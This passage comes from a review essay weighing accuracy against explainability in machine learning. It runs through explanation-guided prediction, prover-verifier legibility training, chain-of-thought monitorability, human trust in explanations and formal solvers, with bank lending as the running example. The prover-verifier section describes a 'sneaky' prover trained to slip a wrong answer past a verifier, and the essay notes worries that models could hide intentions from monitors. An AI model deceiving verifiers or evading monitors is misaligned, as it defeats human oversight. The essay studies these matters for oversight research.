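where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far *Q* is from *P*. The proof is short. A model's expected losses under *P* and *Q* can differ by at most *B* times the total variation distance between them. Choosing a model for *Q* instead of *P* can therefore cost at most twice that amount, and a standard inequality bounds the distance by the square root above. Li also assumes that *D* shrinks as the explanation gets closer to the truth.

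The guarantee is loose. If the loss is the error rate, so that *B* = 1, a divergence of 0.02 allows up to 20 percentage points of extra error, and guaranteeing 2 points or less requires a divergence of 0.0002. The theorem also compares the guided model only with the best possible model, so a black box without explanations might come just as close to the best.

Li's claim that good explanations of this kind exist requires the stronger assumption that a badly wrong explanation can't lead to a nearly optimal model. The Rashomon effect is a reason to doubt that assumption, because equally accurate models can rely on different facts, and they can't all be right about which facts matter.

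Li reports the following accuracy for versions of the system and for the best competing method. The first task is to predict which customers will leave a bank, and the second is to predict which users of a Chinese video platform will click on a live stream.

| Version | Leaving the bank | Clicking on a stream |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without explanations | 90.3% | 65.0% |
| Explanations from a prompt that never changes | 83.8% | 75.1% |
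| Explanations revised after errors | 92.1% | 77.1% |
| Best competing method | 90.2% | 76.1% |

The full system did best on both tasks. But on the bank data, the language model matched the winner of a public competition without any explanations, and adding unrevised explanations made it perform worse. On the click data, accuracy reached 71.1 per cent when Li used irrelevant explanations of the same length with the same repeated training. About half of the 12-point gain over the version without explanations therefore didn't depend on the explanations' content.

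Li did not test an additive model, an important competitor in the debate about readable models. On the bank data, a sparse decision tree came fairly close to Li's system, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.892 compared with 0.912.

Li calls an explanation faithful when it is close to the true relationships between features and outcomes, which differs from describing how the system decided. Li instructs the language model to use only the rules it receives, but the model is still a black box and may draw on something else. Li's results are evidence that a well-tested description of the data can improve predictions, but they don't establish that the rules fully account for any one prediction or that people can use the rules to check a decision.

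### Training a model to be checked

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) measured more directly how requiring checkable solutions affects accuracy. They trained a large language model, the prover, to write solutions that a much smaller one, the verifier, could judge. The solutions were to grade-school math problems with known answers. The researchers hoped that solutions a small model could check would also be easier for people to check.

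The verifier reads a problem *x* and a solution *z* and returns a score *v*(*x*, *z*), which in the theory lies between 0 and 1. Write *c*(*x*, *z*) = 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not. A prover *h* is checkable if two conditions hold:

- **Completeness:** for every problem, *c*(*x*, *h*(*x*)) = 1 and *v*(*x*, *h*(*x*)) = 1. The prover always gives a correct solution, and the verifier accepts it.
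- **Soundness:** for every prover of the same kind and every problem, if the solution is wrong, the verifier gives it a score of 0.

A junior clerk who checks a bank's loan decisions would meet the second condition if no argument, however clever, could persuade her to accept a wrong decision. Neither a person nor a neural network can meet these conditions perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues aimed to meet them approximately.

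The "game" is meant to ensure soundness, because a verifier that has seen only honest mistakes may be easy to fool with a deliberate one. Depending on its prompt, the prover has to convince the verifier of either a correct solution (the helpful role) or a wrong one (the sneaky role). In one late sneaky solution, the prover calculates the cost of painting 1,150 square feet when a gallon covers 400. It gives 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875 and so rounds up to four gallons instead of three. The rest of the solution is correct.

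Training goes in rounds:

1. The researchers split the problems in two, so that the prover and the verifier never train on the same ones.
2. They train a verifier to rank correct solutions above wrong ones, using solutions from the original model and from the provers of all earlier rounds.
3. They train the prover against that verifier by reinforcement learning, assigning it the helpful or sneaky role at random.
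4. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start both models afresh for the next round.

For each solution, let *V′* be the verifier's score minus the average score in a batch of solutions to the same problem. The reward is

$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the answer fits the role,}\\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not,}\\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0. \end{cases}$$

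In the helpful role, a correct and convincing solution with *V′* = 2 earns 2 points, and an equally convincing wrong one loses 2. The last line of the formula puts legibility ahead of accuracy. A correct solution that the verifier finds less convincing than average loses a full point, while a wrong solution that it finds slightly more convincing than average (*V′* = 0.2) loses only 0.2. Some loss of accuracy would be unsurprising under this reward.

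Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went worse. They think the helpful and sneaky solutions quickly developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking any mathematics.

The method also depended on the verifier's size, and worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier was ten times smaller than the low end of that range, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. When it was as large as the prover, accuracy was high but legibility was poor.

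### Forty-five seconds per solution

Kirchner and colleagues then tested whether people could check the solutions. They gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct, and collected 15,983 judgements. Each contractor saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions, worked for no more than four hours, and was never told which judgements were right.

For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of the prover with a reward only for correct answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked each problem in several ways, and became largely unintelligible late in training. The contractors judged them less accurately and more slowly than the original model's solutions. The decline was greatest on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where readers most need to catch mistakes.

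Over successive rounds of checkability training, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging solutions. By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and the prover solved far more problems. It still solved fewer than the prover trained only for correctness, and this gap is called the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the helpful prover's score at 60 per cent and the other prover's at 80 per cent.

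Whether the tax is worth paying depends on what the reader does with the solutions. Suppose, with invented figures for the readers, that people judge 60 per cent of the more accurate model's solutions correctly and 85 per cent of the legible model's, and that they act only on solutions they judge to be right. Out of 100 problems:

| | Trained for correctness | Trained to be checkable |
|---|---|---|
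| Correct solutions | 80 | 60 |
| Correct solutions that readers accept | 48 | 51 |
| Wrong solutions that readers accept | 8 | 6 |

The less accurate model does slightly better on both measures. A reader who accepts every answer should still prefer the more accurate model, because it is right on 20 more problems.

Making solutions legible may reduce accuracy by less than 20 points. Kirchner and colleagues point out that their prover had to solve the problem and present the proof in the same text, which may have limited its accuracy. The helpful prover also got worse near the end of each round, possibly because it shared its weights with the sneaky prover. If so, some of the lost accuracy came from training one model both to help and to deceive, rather than from making it legible. But the problems were easy and their solutions fairly standard, and making solutions checkable might reduce accuracy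 more on harder material.

It is less clear that the training protects people from deliberate deception. The sneaky solutions seemed to get harder for people to catch over the rounds, but that result comes from a pilot with ten contractors. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected their judgements.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suggested using separate models to solve problems and to make the solutions checkable, and Kim and Lee tried it. They first trained a solver for correctness alone, then kept it unchanged while they trained a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier could check. The translator plays a similar game, in which its faithful role is to keep the solver's answer and its sneaky role is to argue for a wrong one. For the sneaky role, the researchers give it the right answer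 to avoid.

They tested the models on 1,024 grade-school problems.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the original game | 22.3% |

Accuracy hardly changed when the translator rewrote the solutions. The training made that outcome very likely, because it penalised the translator whenever it changed the solver's answer. The result shows that solutions can be made legible with little loss of accuracy only if the translations are in fact legible, and Kim and Lee did not test that with people. They observed that the translations became shorter and more structured over the rounds.

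The 22.3 per cent is also a doubtful measure of how much accuracy the split preserves. It is 34.7 points below the solver, a much larger gap than in the original experiment. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their version of the original game gave the model no room to reason before writing its proof, which could have been another main cause of the tax. A fairer comparison would let one model reason privately and then write a checkable proof. The models were also small and old by 2026 standards. The solver and translator were versions of the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 2023, and a system that solves only 57 per cent of such problems is a weak stand-in for a capable one.

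Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, which happened 99.8 per cent of the time. This measure does not cover the steps in between. If the bank's solver refused an applicant because of her surname, a translation that justified the refusal using the lending rules would still count as faithful. A clear proof of the right answer may not describe how the system found it. Kirchner and colleagues accept this limit. They treat legibility and explainability as separate properties, and think correctness matters more than understanding in high-stakes settings.

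Requiring the translator to match the solver's answer is more troubling when that answer is wrong, as it was for 43 per cent of the problems. Kim and Lee note in their proof that the faithful translator then has the same task as the sneaky one, which is to convince the verifier of a wrong answer. Their training reward discourages this only weakly. When the solver's answer is wrong, a translation that is more convincing than average loses at most about 1.7 points, while a less convincing one loses 2. A translation would ideally make the solver's mistake easier to see, but a translator that has to preserve only the answer may replace an obvious error with one that is harder to notice.

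Splitting the jobs has an advantage beyond accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues worry that training a model's chain of thought to look good could teach the model to hide its intentions. A translator leaves the original chain of thought unchanged, so an auditor can compare it with the polished version, though this works only if the original is informative.

### Paying with computing power

Researchers call a chain of thought monitorable if someone reading it can tell what the model is doing, especially whether it is misbehaving. In 2025 and 2026, several groups studied whether developers have to give something up to keep chains of thought monitorable.

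*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) scores chains of thought for legibility (whether a person could follow them) and coverage (whether they contain all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer). Several leading models scored high on both on difficult problems, without any special training for it. This suggests that accurate models don't inevitably write in the unreadable style that Kirchner and colleagues saw. However, a language model did the scoring, and it may follow text that a person couldn't follow in 45 seconds. Emmons and colleagues also caution that their method measures how models reason by default and can't replace tests on models that are trying to evade a monitor.

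OpenAI found that making a model easier to monitor mainly requires more computing power. Its paper *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* (2025) reports that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at its current scale doesn't seem to make them much harder to monitor. A developer can therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model can be about as capable and easier to monitor, but it needs extra computation for each answer, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax.

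The size of that tax depends on how much longer the smaller model has to think. The computation for an answer is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens written. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters writes 500 tokens, and one with 25 billion needs 4,000 tokens to do as well. The smaller model then uses twice the computation:

$$\frac{25 \times 4{,}000}{100 \times 500} = 2.$$

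For a loan decision worth thousands of dollars, a bank would hardly notice the added expense of having a smaller model reason for longer. The expense would be noticeable for a company that answers millions of questions a day, and its users would also wait longer. No smaller model can match the most capable model reasoning at full length, so its developer can't gain monitorability by switching to a smaller model without losing capability.

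These results came from OpenAI, which makes many of the models it tested. The full paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, reports that on a subset of the tests, OpenAI's models tended to be more monitorable than other companies' models at maximum reasoning effort. Outsiders can now check some of this work because *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the test datasets and the code for the main measure. It also added a filter that makes some estimates less sensitive to noise.

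*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds a weak link between monitorability and capability in smaller models during training, and its direction varies by model and subject. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the link was positive on mathematics but often negative on other subjects. In a model with four billion, it was negative on mathematics and positive on programming. Only one case looks like a direct trade-off. Training the smaller model to follow instructions made it highly monitorable but substantially worse at its tasks. However, that model is very small, and the training material may have caused the decline, since practising instruction-following gave the model no practice in mathematics.

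A chain of thought can become more informative for a monitor while becoming harder for a loan applicant to follow. An automated monitor can read thousands of tokens about one loan and flag the line that mentions the applicant's surname. The applicant is more like the contractors, who did worse as the solutions grew longer, so she may need a short account of the decision that someone else has compared with the full record.

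## Which explanations do people prefer, and what accuracy would they give up for them?

A bank's explanation may convince a refused applicant without helping them judge whether the decision was right. Researchers have measured both effects and found that the explanations people rate highest are often not the ones that help them most. Other studies ask people to choose between an accurate system and one they can understand, and their choices depend on what the system is for.

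### What makes people like an explanation

Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, looked for the qualities behind people's preferences. They used the reasoning questions from two public collections (1,367 from one and 80 from the other) in which people had picked the better of two chatbot answers. Three language models scored the reasoning in each answer on 12 attributes, and the three lead authors scored a sample by hand. The researchers then trained boosted trees to predict people's choices from the scores, and used SHAP to find which attributes the predictions relied on.

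Four sets of scores for each of two collections produced eight rankings of attributes. Correctness was in the top five in all eight, completeness in seven, plausibility in five and faithfulness in only one.

People who compare two answers can't see how the model reached either one, so faithfulness could hardly have influenced them much. The scorers couldn't see it either, so their faithfulness scores are guesses. The correctness result is also harder to interpret than it looks, because that score covers the answer as well as the steps. A person who simply picks the right answer will therefore seem to prefer its explanation. Such ratings partly measure accuracy, and can't show how people would choose if a better explanation came with a worse answer.

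In *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Domnich, Välja and colleagues asked 206 people to rate 30 explanations on eight scales. Each explanation named a change that would have reversed a decision. The researchers based the explanations on the output of standard algorithms, but altered some to get a wide range of quality, and included suggestions that nobody could follow, such as changing one's age. Average satisfaction per explanation ranged from 1.4 to 5.21 on a six-point scale. People were more satisfied with explanations they rated as feasible, consistent, complete and trustworthy. Most of the ratings rose and fell together, which suggests that people judge an explanation as a whole. On average, they found the explanations slightly too simple.

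In this study, trust meant believing that the suggested change would work, but the raters could not test this. They might trust "You would have got the loan if you had owed 14,000" even if the bank would still have refused. They would probably rate "You would have got the loan if you were ten years younger" low on feasibility and fairness. If the bank's model does discriminate by age, that statement is true, and an auditor would want to see it more than any other.

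Domnich and colleagues also trained language models to predict the human ratings, so that developers can compare methods without running a new survey each time. Training a system to maximize these predicted ratings could teach it to leave out reasons people don't want to hear.

### Are the preferred explanations faithful?

Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) found in *Mind the Gap* that language models' explanations match human judgement better than they match the models' own decisions. They tested models with between one billion and 70 billion parameters on three classification tasks. Some explanations named a change to the input that would have reversed the answer. Others picked out the parts of the input that supposedly mattered, and these largely agreed with human judgement but did not fully follow the model's decision process. Randl and colleagues think the model generates a suitable-sounding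 explanation from patterns in its training data. The explanation from a bank's model may therefore cite missed payments because people usually cite them when they refuse loans.

The second kind often failed to change the model's answer, but this fault is easier to repair. Randl and colleagues had the model write several varied candidates and kept one that passed a validity check, though an explanation that passes may still be far from minimal. If each attempt had an independent 40 per cent chance of being valid, six attempts would produce at least one valid explanation about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6⁶ ≈ 0.95). In their experiments, this method took on average a sixteenth of the time SHAP needed and gave explanations that were both plausible and valid.

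Some evidence suggests that people prefer explanations that are also useful. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, gave one model's chain of thought to other models after removing any explicit statement of the answer. On medical calculations, this raised agreement between models from 25 per cent to as much as 66 per cent. Fifteen researchers in computing or healthcare then rated chains of thought from four sources and preferred those that produced more agreement.

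However, the models also agreed more often on wrong answers, and an explanation that leads every reader to the same mistake isn't useful to someone who needs the right answer, even if it is clear and persuasive. Average accuracy was between 38 and 40 per cent whichever of the four sources' reasoning the other models used. The raters found gpt-oss's reasoning much less clear than that of a model called DAPO, but models given gpt-oss's reasoning were right 39 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for those given DAPO's. The raters only gave opinions on the explanations and didn't use them to solve anything, partly because many lacked the medical knowledge to do so.

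### Do explanations help people catch wrong answers?

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested people who mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves and so had to rely on an explanation. The participants were high-school graduates, and the problems came from a hard Indian entrance exam in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each participant saw eight answers from a language model, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups, and each group saw different explanations.

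| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall | Found the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

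People found the one-sided argument helpful most often and the full chain of thought least often, although the chain of thought led to slightly better judgements. Their opinions of individual explanations were also a poor guide to how well they judged the answers. When readers found a chain of thought helpful, they accepted 86.7 per cent of answers and judged 55.8 per cent correctly, compared with 35.6 per cent and 66.7 per cent when they found it unhelpful. Readers apparently took an unconvincing chain of thought as a useful sign that the answer might be wrong.

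Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are right, but their figures only partly support this. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points. The chain of thought raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones, so people who read it got better at distinguishing the two.

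The researchers' main measure also fits poorly with their conclusion. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

$$\text{false trust} = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all answers accepted}}.$$

It was highest, at 47.3 per cent, among people who saw no explanation. It was 43.9 per cent with the one-sided argument, 41.9 per cent with the chain of thought and 40.9 per cent with arguments on both sides. Palod and colleagues suggest that people without an explanation knew too little to tell right answers from wrong ones. That is plausible, but it also means that every kind of explanation helped somewhat.

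They recommend giving arguments on both sides, the only format that clearly lowered acceptance of wrong answers while raising acceptance of right ones. The evidence that it lowered acceptance of wrong answers is thin. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the difference between two groups has a standard error of around seven points, about the same size as the drop from 54.2 to 46.9 per cent.

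The best format may also depend on how accurate the system is. Half the answers in the experiment were wrong, far more than most users would tolerate. Suppose instead that 90 of every 100 answers are right, and that people accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment. They would judge about 72 answers correctly with the chain of thought, 66 with arguments on both sides and 59 with no explanation. But someone who accepted every answer would be right 90 times. For such a system, an explanation improves people's decisions only if it helps them find the few wrong answers without making them doubt many of the right ones.

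### Clearer layouts

In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had a language model divide its reasoning into self-contained steps, each with a stated goal, premises and partial result. Readers could click on a step to see which earlier steps it depended on. The format didn't reduce accuracy. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model solved 95.9 per cent of grade-school mathematics problems with it and 95.3 per cent with ordinary reasoning.

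Eighty people then checked four solutions each, two right and two wrong, presented either in the structured format or as ordinary reasoning. On seven-point scales, people rated the structured version higher for ease of use (6.09 against 5.69) and usefulness (5.83 against 5.43), but there was no evidence that it helped them check solutions. They judged 62 per cent of solutions correctly with the structured version and 68 per cent with ordinary reasoning. The gap was larger for recognising at least one mistake, which 13 of 37 people did with the structured version and 24 of 43 did with ordinary reasoning. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

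The structured solutions were about three times as long, so Schröppel suspects that their length cancelled out the benefits of the structure. Length also seemed to hurt the contractors in Kirchner and colleagues' 45-second test.

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested six formats for presenting reasoning from GPT-5 on 50 participants. Some of the reasoning contained one planted error, which participants had to locate. The table shows ordinary step-by-step reasoning and the two structured formats participants liked best.

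| Format | Chosen as best overall | Planted errors located | False alarms on sound reasoning | Ease of understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% | 4.12 |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% | 3.62 |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% | 3.28 |

Lim and colleagues report a mismatch between the formats people prefer and the ones that help them check. The large gap in locating errors between the first two rows supports this, but the preference is slight, with 13 people choosing the plan and 11 choosing ordinary steps. When participants rated each format right after using it, they rated ordinary steps easiest to understand and said they would rely on them most.

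The false-alarm rates are based on few judgements. Each person checked one problem in each format, and only some of those versions were free of errors. Rates of 7.7 and 19.2 per cent would correspond to two and five false alarms in 26 judgements. The formats also differed in which problems contained errors, because Lim and colleagues could plant errors in factual questions for only two of the six formats.

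### The errors that readers miss

Some faults in an explanation are much easier to notice than others. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues showed each of 800 people a picture, a short description of a social situation, and a model's moral judgement of the situation, with reasons. The reasons were either sound or contained one planted fault. Participants said whether they saw an error, how much they agreed with the judgement, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

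| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | Agreement (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Leaves out a necessary step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradicts itself | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invents a detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Readers missed about 60 per cent of the omissions. Park and colleagues also found that omissions were the most common fault in reasoning that models wrote without tampering. In loan decisions, the most worrying failure is leaving out a reason such as the applicant's surname. That omission should be even harder to spot than the missing steps in the experiment, which left gaps in the argument, because a paragraph about debts and missed payments can be complete without the surname.

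Confident words such as "definitely" and "obvious" made readers less likely to report an error, cutting the odds by about 40 per cent compared with neutral wording. If half the readers would report an error when the wording was neutral, about 38 per cent would do so when it was confident. Confident wording had no measurable effect on trust or agreement, so a survey of how much people trusted the system would have missed this drop in error reports.

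Park and colleagues also found that people who agreed with a judgement were less likely to report an error, and they suggest that agreement makes people less critical. The correlation could equally arise because people who noticed an error in the argument then reasonably agreed less, especially since everyone answered the question about errors first.

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested explanations that already score well for quality, using language models instead of people as the readers. A boosted-tree model forecast a household's weekly electricity use, and a language model turned each forecast's SHAP values into prose. Across five experiments and 2,730 judgements, the prose never improved accuracy. The researchers report that it raised the readers' confidence, and that uninformative text had a similar effect. It also seemed to make the readers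 worse at noticing forecasts that were unreliable because the input was unlike the training data.

In one experiment, the language models acting as readers had to say whether a forecast was wrong by a small, medium, large or very large percentage. They were right 41.7 per cent of the time with the SHAP values and general performance figures, and 39.2 per cent when they also had the prose, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Always answering "medium" would have been right for 29 of the 60 forecasts, or 48 per cent. The task may have been a poor test, since knowing which features produced a forecast doesn't help much in judging how far off it will be. The prose also didn't raise the readers' confidence significantly above the level with the figures alone. Language models may not react to a reassuring paragraph as a loan officer would.

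### How much accuracy would people give up?

In *Explainability Versus Accuracy of Machine Learning Models*, Hammann and Wouters (2025) asked 40 cost experts at a German car manufacturer to choose between models for estimating how a design change would affect a car's cost, a task the experts knew well. They considered 16 versions of the task. For each version, they chose one of three models after seeing how accurate each model had been on the company's data.

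| Model | Average error (normalised) | Explainability, as rated by the experts (1 to 7) | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with similar past products | 13.84 | 6.69 | 27% |
| Linear regression | 10.96 | 6.08 | 47% |
| Boosted regression | 8.77 | 2.67 | 26% |

The experts passed over the most accurate model in about three-quarters of their 640 choices. Linear regression had an error 25 per cent larger than that model's, and the comparison with past products had one 58 per cent larger. Averaged over all their choices, the experts accepted an error about 27 per cent larger than the best model's. Accuracy still mattered to them. On a ten-point scale from accuracy to explainability, their average answer was 5.68, almost exactly in the middle. Their favourite model was nearly as explainable as the simplest one and considerably more accurate.

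Hammann and Wouters expected people to want more explainability when a task is uncertain, because they then need to question the model, compare its results with their own estimates and defend the figures to colleagues. The results mostly supported this. Explainability mattered more when the project was unpredictable, the estimate covered a whole car instead of one component, costs were far above target, or development was at an early stage. In such cases, the estimate starts a discussion about the design, and experts can contribute little to that discussion if they can't explain what produced the estimate.

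These choices had no consequences for the experts, most of whom had little experience of machine learning. The researchers also picked the three models because they differed in accuracy and explainability, so the experts had to give up one to get the other. They had no option like the additive models that come close to the accuracy of black boxes on many tabular datasets. The study therefore measures how much accuracy these experts say they would give up if they had to, but it doesn't test whether the trade-off is necessary.

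In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Nussberger, Luo and colleagues report seven studies with 2,475 members of the public. Participants wanted AI systems to be interpretable, especially when a decision had high stakes or allocated something scarce. But in those same conditions, they put accuracy first when they had to choose between the two. These findings are compatible because people can care more about both qualities as the stakes rise.

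Citizens' juries, in which ordinary people hear evidence and discuss it before voting, suggest that preferences also depend on where the AI is used. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two British juries of 18 people that each met for five days. The jurors favoured accuracy in two healthcare scenarios, but in recruitment and criminal justice they valued explainability as much as accuracy or more. They wanted explanations partly because these could help people improve their prospects and make bias easier to find. The juries didn't consider lending, but both reasons apply to it.

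The cost experts and the jurors also wanted explanations for different purposes. An expert uses the model repeatedly and has to work with its results, while a patient or job applicant is the subject of a single decision. A bank could need explanations for both purposes, because its loan officers have to defend its decisions and applicants are affected by them.

### Should accuracy come first?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that medicine should put accuracy ahead of explainability. He points out that doctors already rely on treatments they can't fully explain. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and lithium still lacks a settled explanation. Medicine has also had many convincing theories that led to useless or harmful treatments. London concludes that carefully testing whether a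 system works for a particular purpose and group of patients protects patients better than requiring doctors to understand it.

The human experiments give this argument some support because they show that a wrong answer can come with a persuasive explanation. A hospital that chose a less accurate system for its agreeable explanations might harm patients without helping doctors notice the system's mistakes.

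Rudin replies that the choice is often unnecessary because an interpretable model can be just as accurate. Another reply is that the testing London relies on may not show how a model will perform elsewhere. Grote and Buchholz note in *Shaking up the dogma* that nobody can guarantee in advance that a model's outputs will be correct, and that any guarantee depends on conditions such as whether the data represent the setting where people will use it. A system may pass a careful trial at one hospital and fail at another with different equipment or patients. Specialists might see from a readable model that it relies on something peculiar to the first hospital. This is a reason to prefer models that specialists can inspect, but it gives little support to adding a written explanation to a black box, since the explanation can leave out the feature that caused the failure.

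London's argument also doesn't fully apply to lending. A patient mainly wants a treatment that works, and can often learn whether it did. When a bank refuses a loan, neither the bank nor the applicant ever learns whether she would have repaid it. She may also want to contest the decision or change her circumstances, and an accuracy figure for all applicants doesn't help her do either.

Many philosophers consider the choice between accuracy and interpretability a moral one. They often start from the argument from inductive risk. Evidence never settles a question completely, so anyone who acts on it must decide how much is enough, and that depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. When a bank decides how sure it must be that a borrower will default before it refuses a loan, it weighs its own losses against the harm to people who would have repaid. On this view, choosing between an accurate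 model and an interpretable one involves a similar judgement about whose interests matter.

Grote and Buchholz accept that moral values enter into machine learning, but argue that this particular choice doesn't always need them. They distinguish epistemic values, which help people acquire true beliefs, from non-epistemic ones, which promote moral or social goods. They then set two conditions for a genuine trade-off:

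1. Someone must choose between two aims that can't both be met.
2. The choice must be hard, meaning that each option is better in some relevant way and neither is as good as the other in every relevant way.

The first condition fails if a readable model is as accurate as any black box for the task. The second can fail if the task makes one option clearly better for gaining knowledge. For example, a scientist studying how variables relate to each other may learn more from a readable model, even if a black box predicts slightly better. Grote and Buchholz conclude that once people have specified where and why they will use a system, they can choose on epistemic grounds, because either one model meets both aims or one option is better for gaining knowledge.

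Their argument is strongest where the first condition fails. A bank that finds an additive model as accurate as its boosted trees can choose it without a moral theory. Where a real gap in accuracy remains, the choice depends largely on how the bank specifies the system's purpose, which can involve moral values. If the purpose is only to predict defaults, the more accurate model is better. If the system must also give refused applicants grounds that they can check and contest, a readable model may be better even if it makes a few more mistakes. The bank can use facts about the two models to decide which one suits each purpose, but not to decide whether it owes applicants those grounds.

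## Does a formal solver decide better than a language model reasoning on its own?

A bank that wants to give rejected applicants reasons they can contest could write its lending rules as logic and have an SMT solver apply them. The solver's reasons would be the actual basis for each decision, whereas a language model's chain of thought may not be. But someone must first translate the rules and the applicant's file into formulas. Researchers increasingly use language models for this translation, which they call autoformalization.

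So far, solvers working from such translations have mostly made less accurate decisions than language models reasoning on their own. Translation errors seem to cause most of the lost accuracy, since the solver follows the logic correctly.

### From a contract clause to a verdict

The language model reads a text, the premise *P*, and a claim about it, the hypothesis *H*. It writes both in first-order logic, a formal language with symbols for "for every" (∀), "there is" (∃), "and" (∧) and "not" (¬). The solver then tests which formulas can be true together, and there are three possible verdicts:

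- **Entailment:** *P* and ¬*H* cannot both hold, so the claim must be true if the text is.
- **Contradiction:** *P* and *H* cannot both hold.
- **Neutral:** *P* can hold with *H* and also with ¬*H*, so the text leaves the matter open.

The annotation guidelines written by Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, include this clause: "The recipient shall not disclose confidential information to third parties." Let *C*(*x*) mean that item *x* is confidential, *T*(*y*) that *y* is a third party, and *D*(*x*, *y*) that the recipient may disclose *x* to *y*. The clause becomes

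$$P:\quad \forall x\,\forall y\;\big(C(x)\wedge T(y)\rightarrow \neg D(x,y)\big).$$

The hypothesis "The recipient may disclose confidential information to third parties" becomes

$$H:\quad \exists x\,\exists y\;\big(C(x)\wedge T(y)\wedge D(x,y)\big).$$

*H* requires at least one case of exactly what *P* forbids. The two can't both hold, so the verdict is contradiction.

Suppose someone asks whether the clause stops the recipient from sending a customer list *l* to a rival firm *r*. The hypothesis is ¬*D*(*l*, *r*). The solver finds that *P* is consistent with the hypothesis and also with its opposite, *D*(*l*, *r*), since the list might not be confidential. The verdict is therefore neutral. Most people would say the clause forbids sending the list, because they would assume that the list is confidential and that a rival is a third party. If the translator adds those assumptions as *C*(*l*)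 and *T*(*r*), the verdict changes to entailment.

### What the solver guarantees

The solver guarantees that its verdict follows from the formulas. It can't guarantee that the formulas mean the same as the text, and a small choice in translation can change the verdict. For example, a translator might read "may disclose confidential information to third parties" as a general permission:

$$\forall x\,\forall y\;\big(C(x)\wedge T(y)\rightarrow D(x,y)\big).$$

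This no longer contradicts the clause, although it looks reasonable. If nothing is confidential, the ban and the permission are both true because neither applies to anything, so the solver returns neutral. Wang and colleagues instructed their models to rule out empty cases like this one.

A translation that contradicts itself causes the opposite problem. If *P* can never be true, then *P* and ¬*H* can never both be true, so the solver counts every hypothesis *H* as entailed. If two formulas in a bank's rules contradicted each other, the solver could prove both that the bank should refuse every applicant and that it should refuse none.

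### Four methods on real contracts

Wang and colleagues tested the pipeline on ContractNLI, a dataset drawn from 607 real non-disclosure agreements. Its original labels reflect how people interpret contracts, so they relabelled a sample using the strict definitions above. They changed 109 labels, 89 of them to neutral. For instance, one clause lets the recipient use information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". This doesn't strictly entail that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement might not state why the information was disclosed.

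They then added altered hypotheses that supplied missing assumptions, bringing the total to 610 examples. (They report relabelling 400 examples, but their label counts add up to 500.) Always answering "neutral" would be right 48 per cent of the time. People find the task hard too. Two annotators chose the same label for 81 per cent of examples. They disagreed mostly about whether a claim was entailed or neutral, and a logician settled the disputes.

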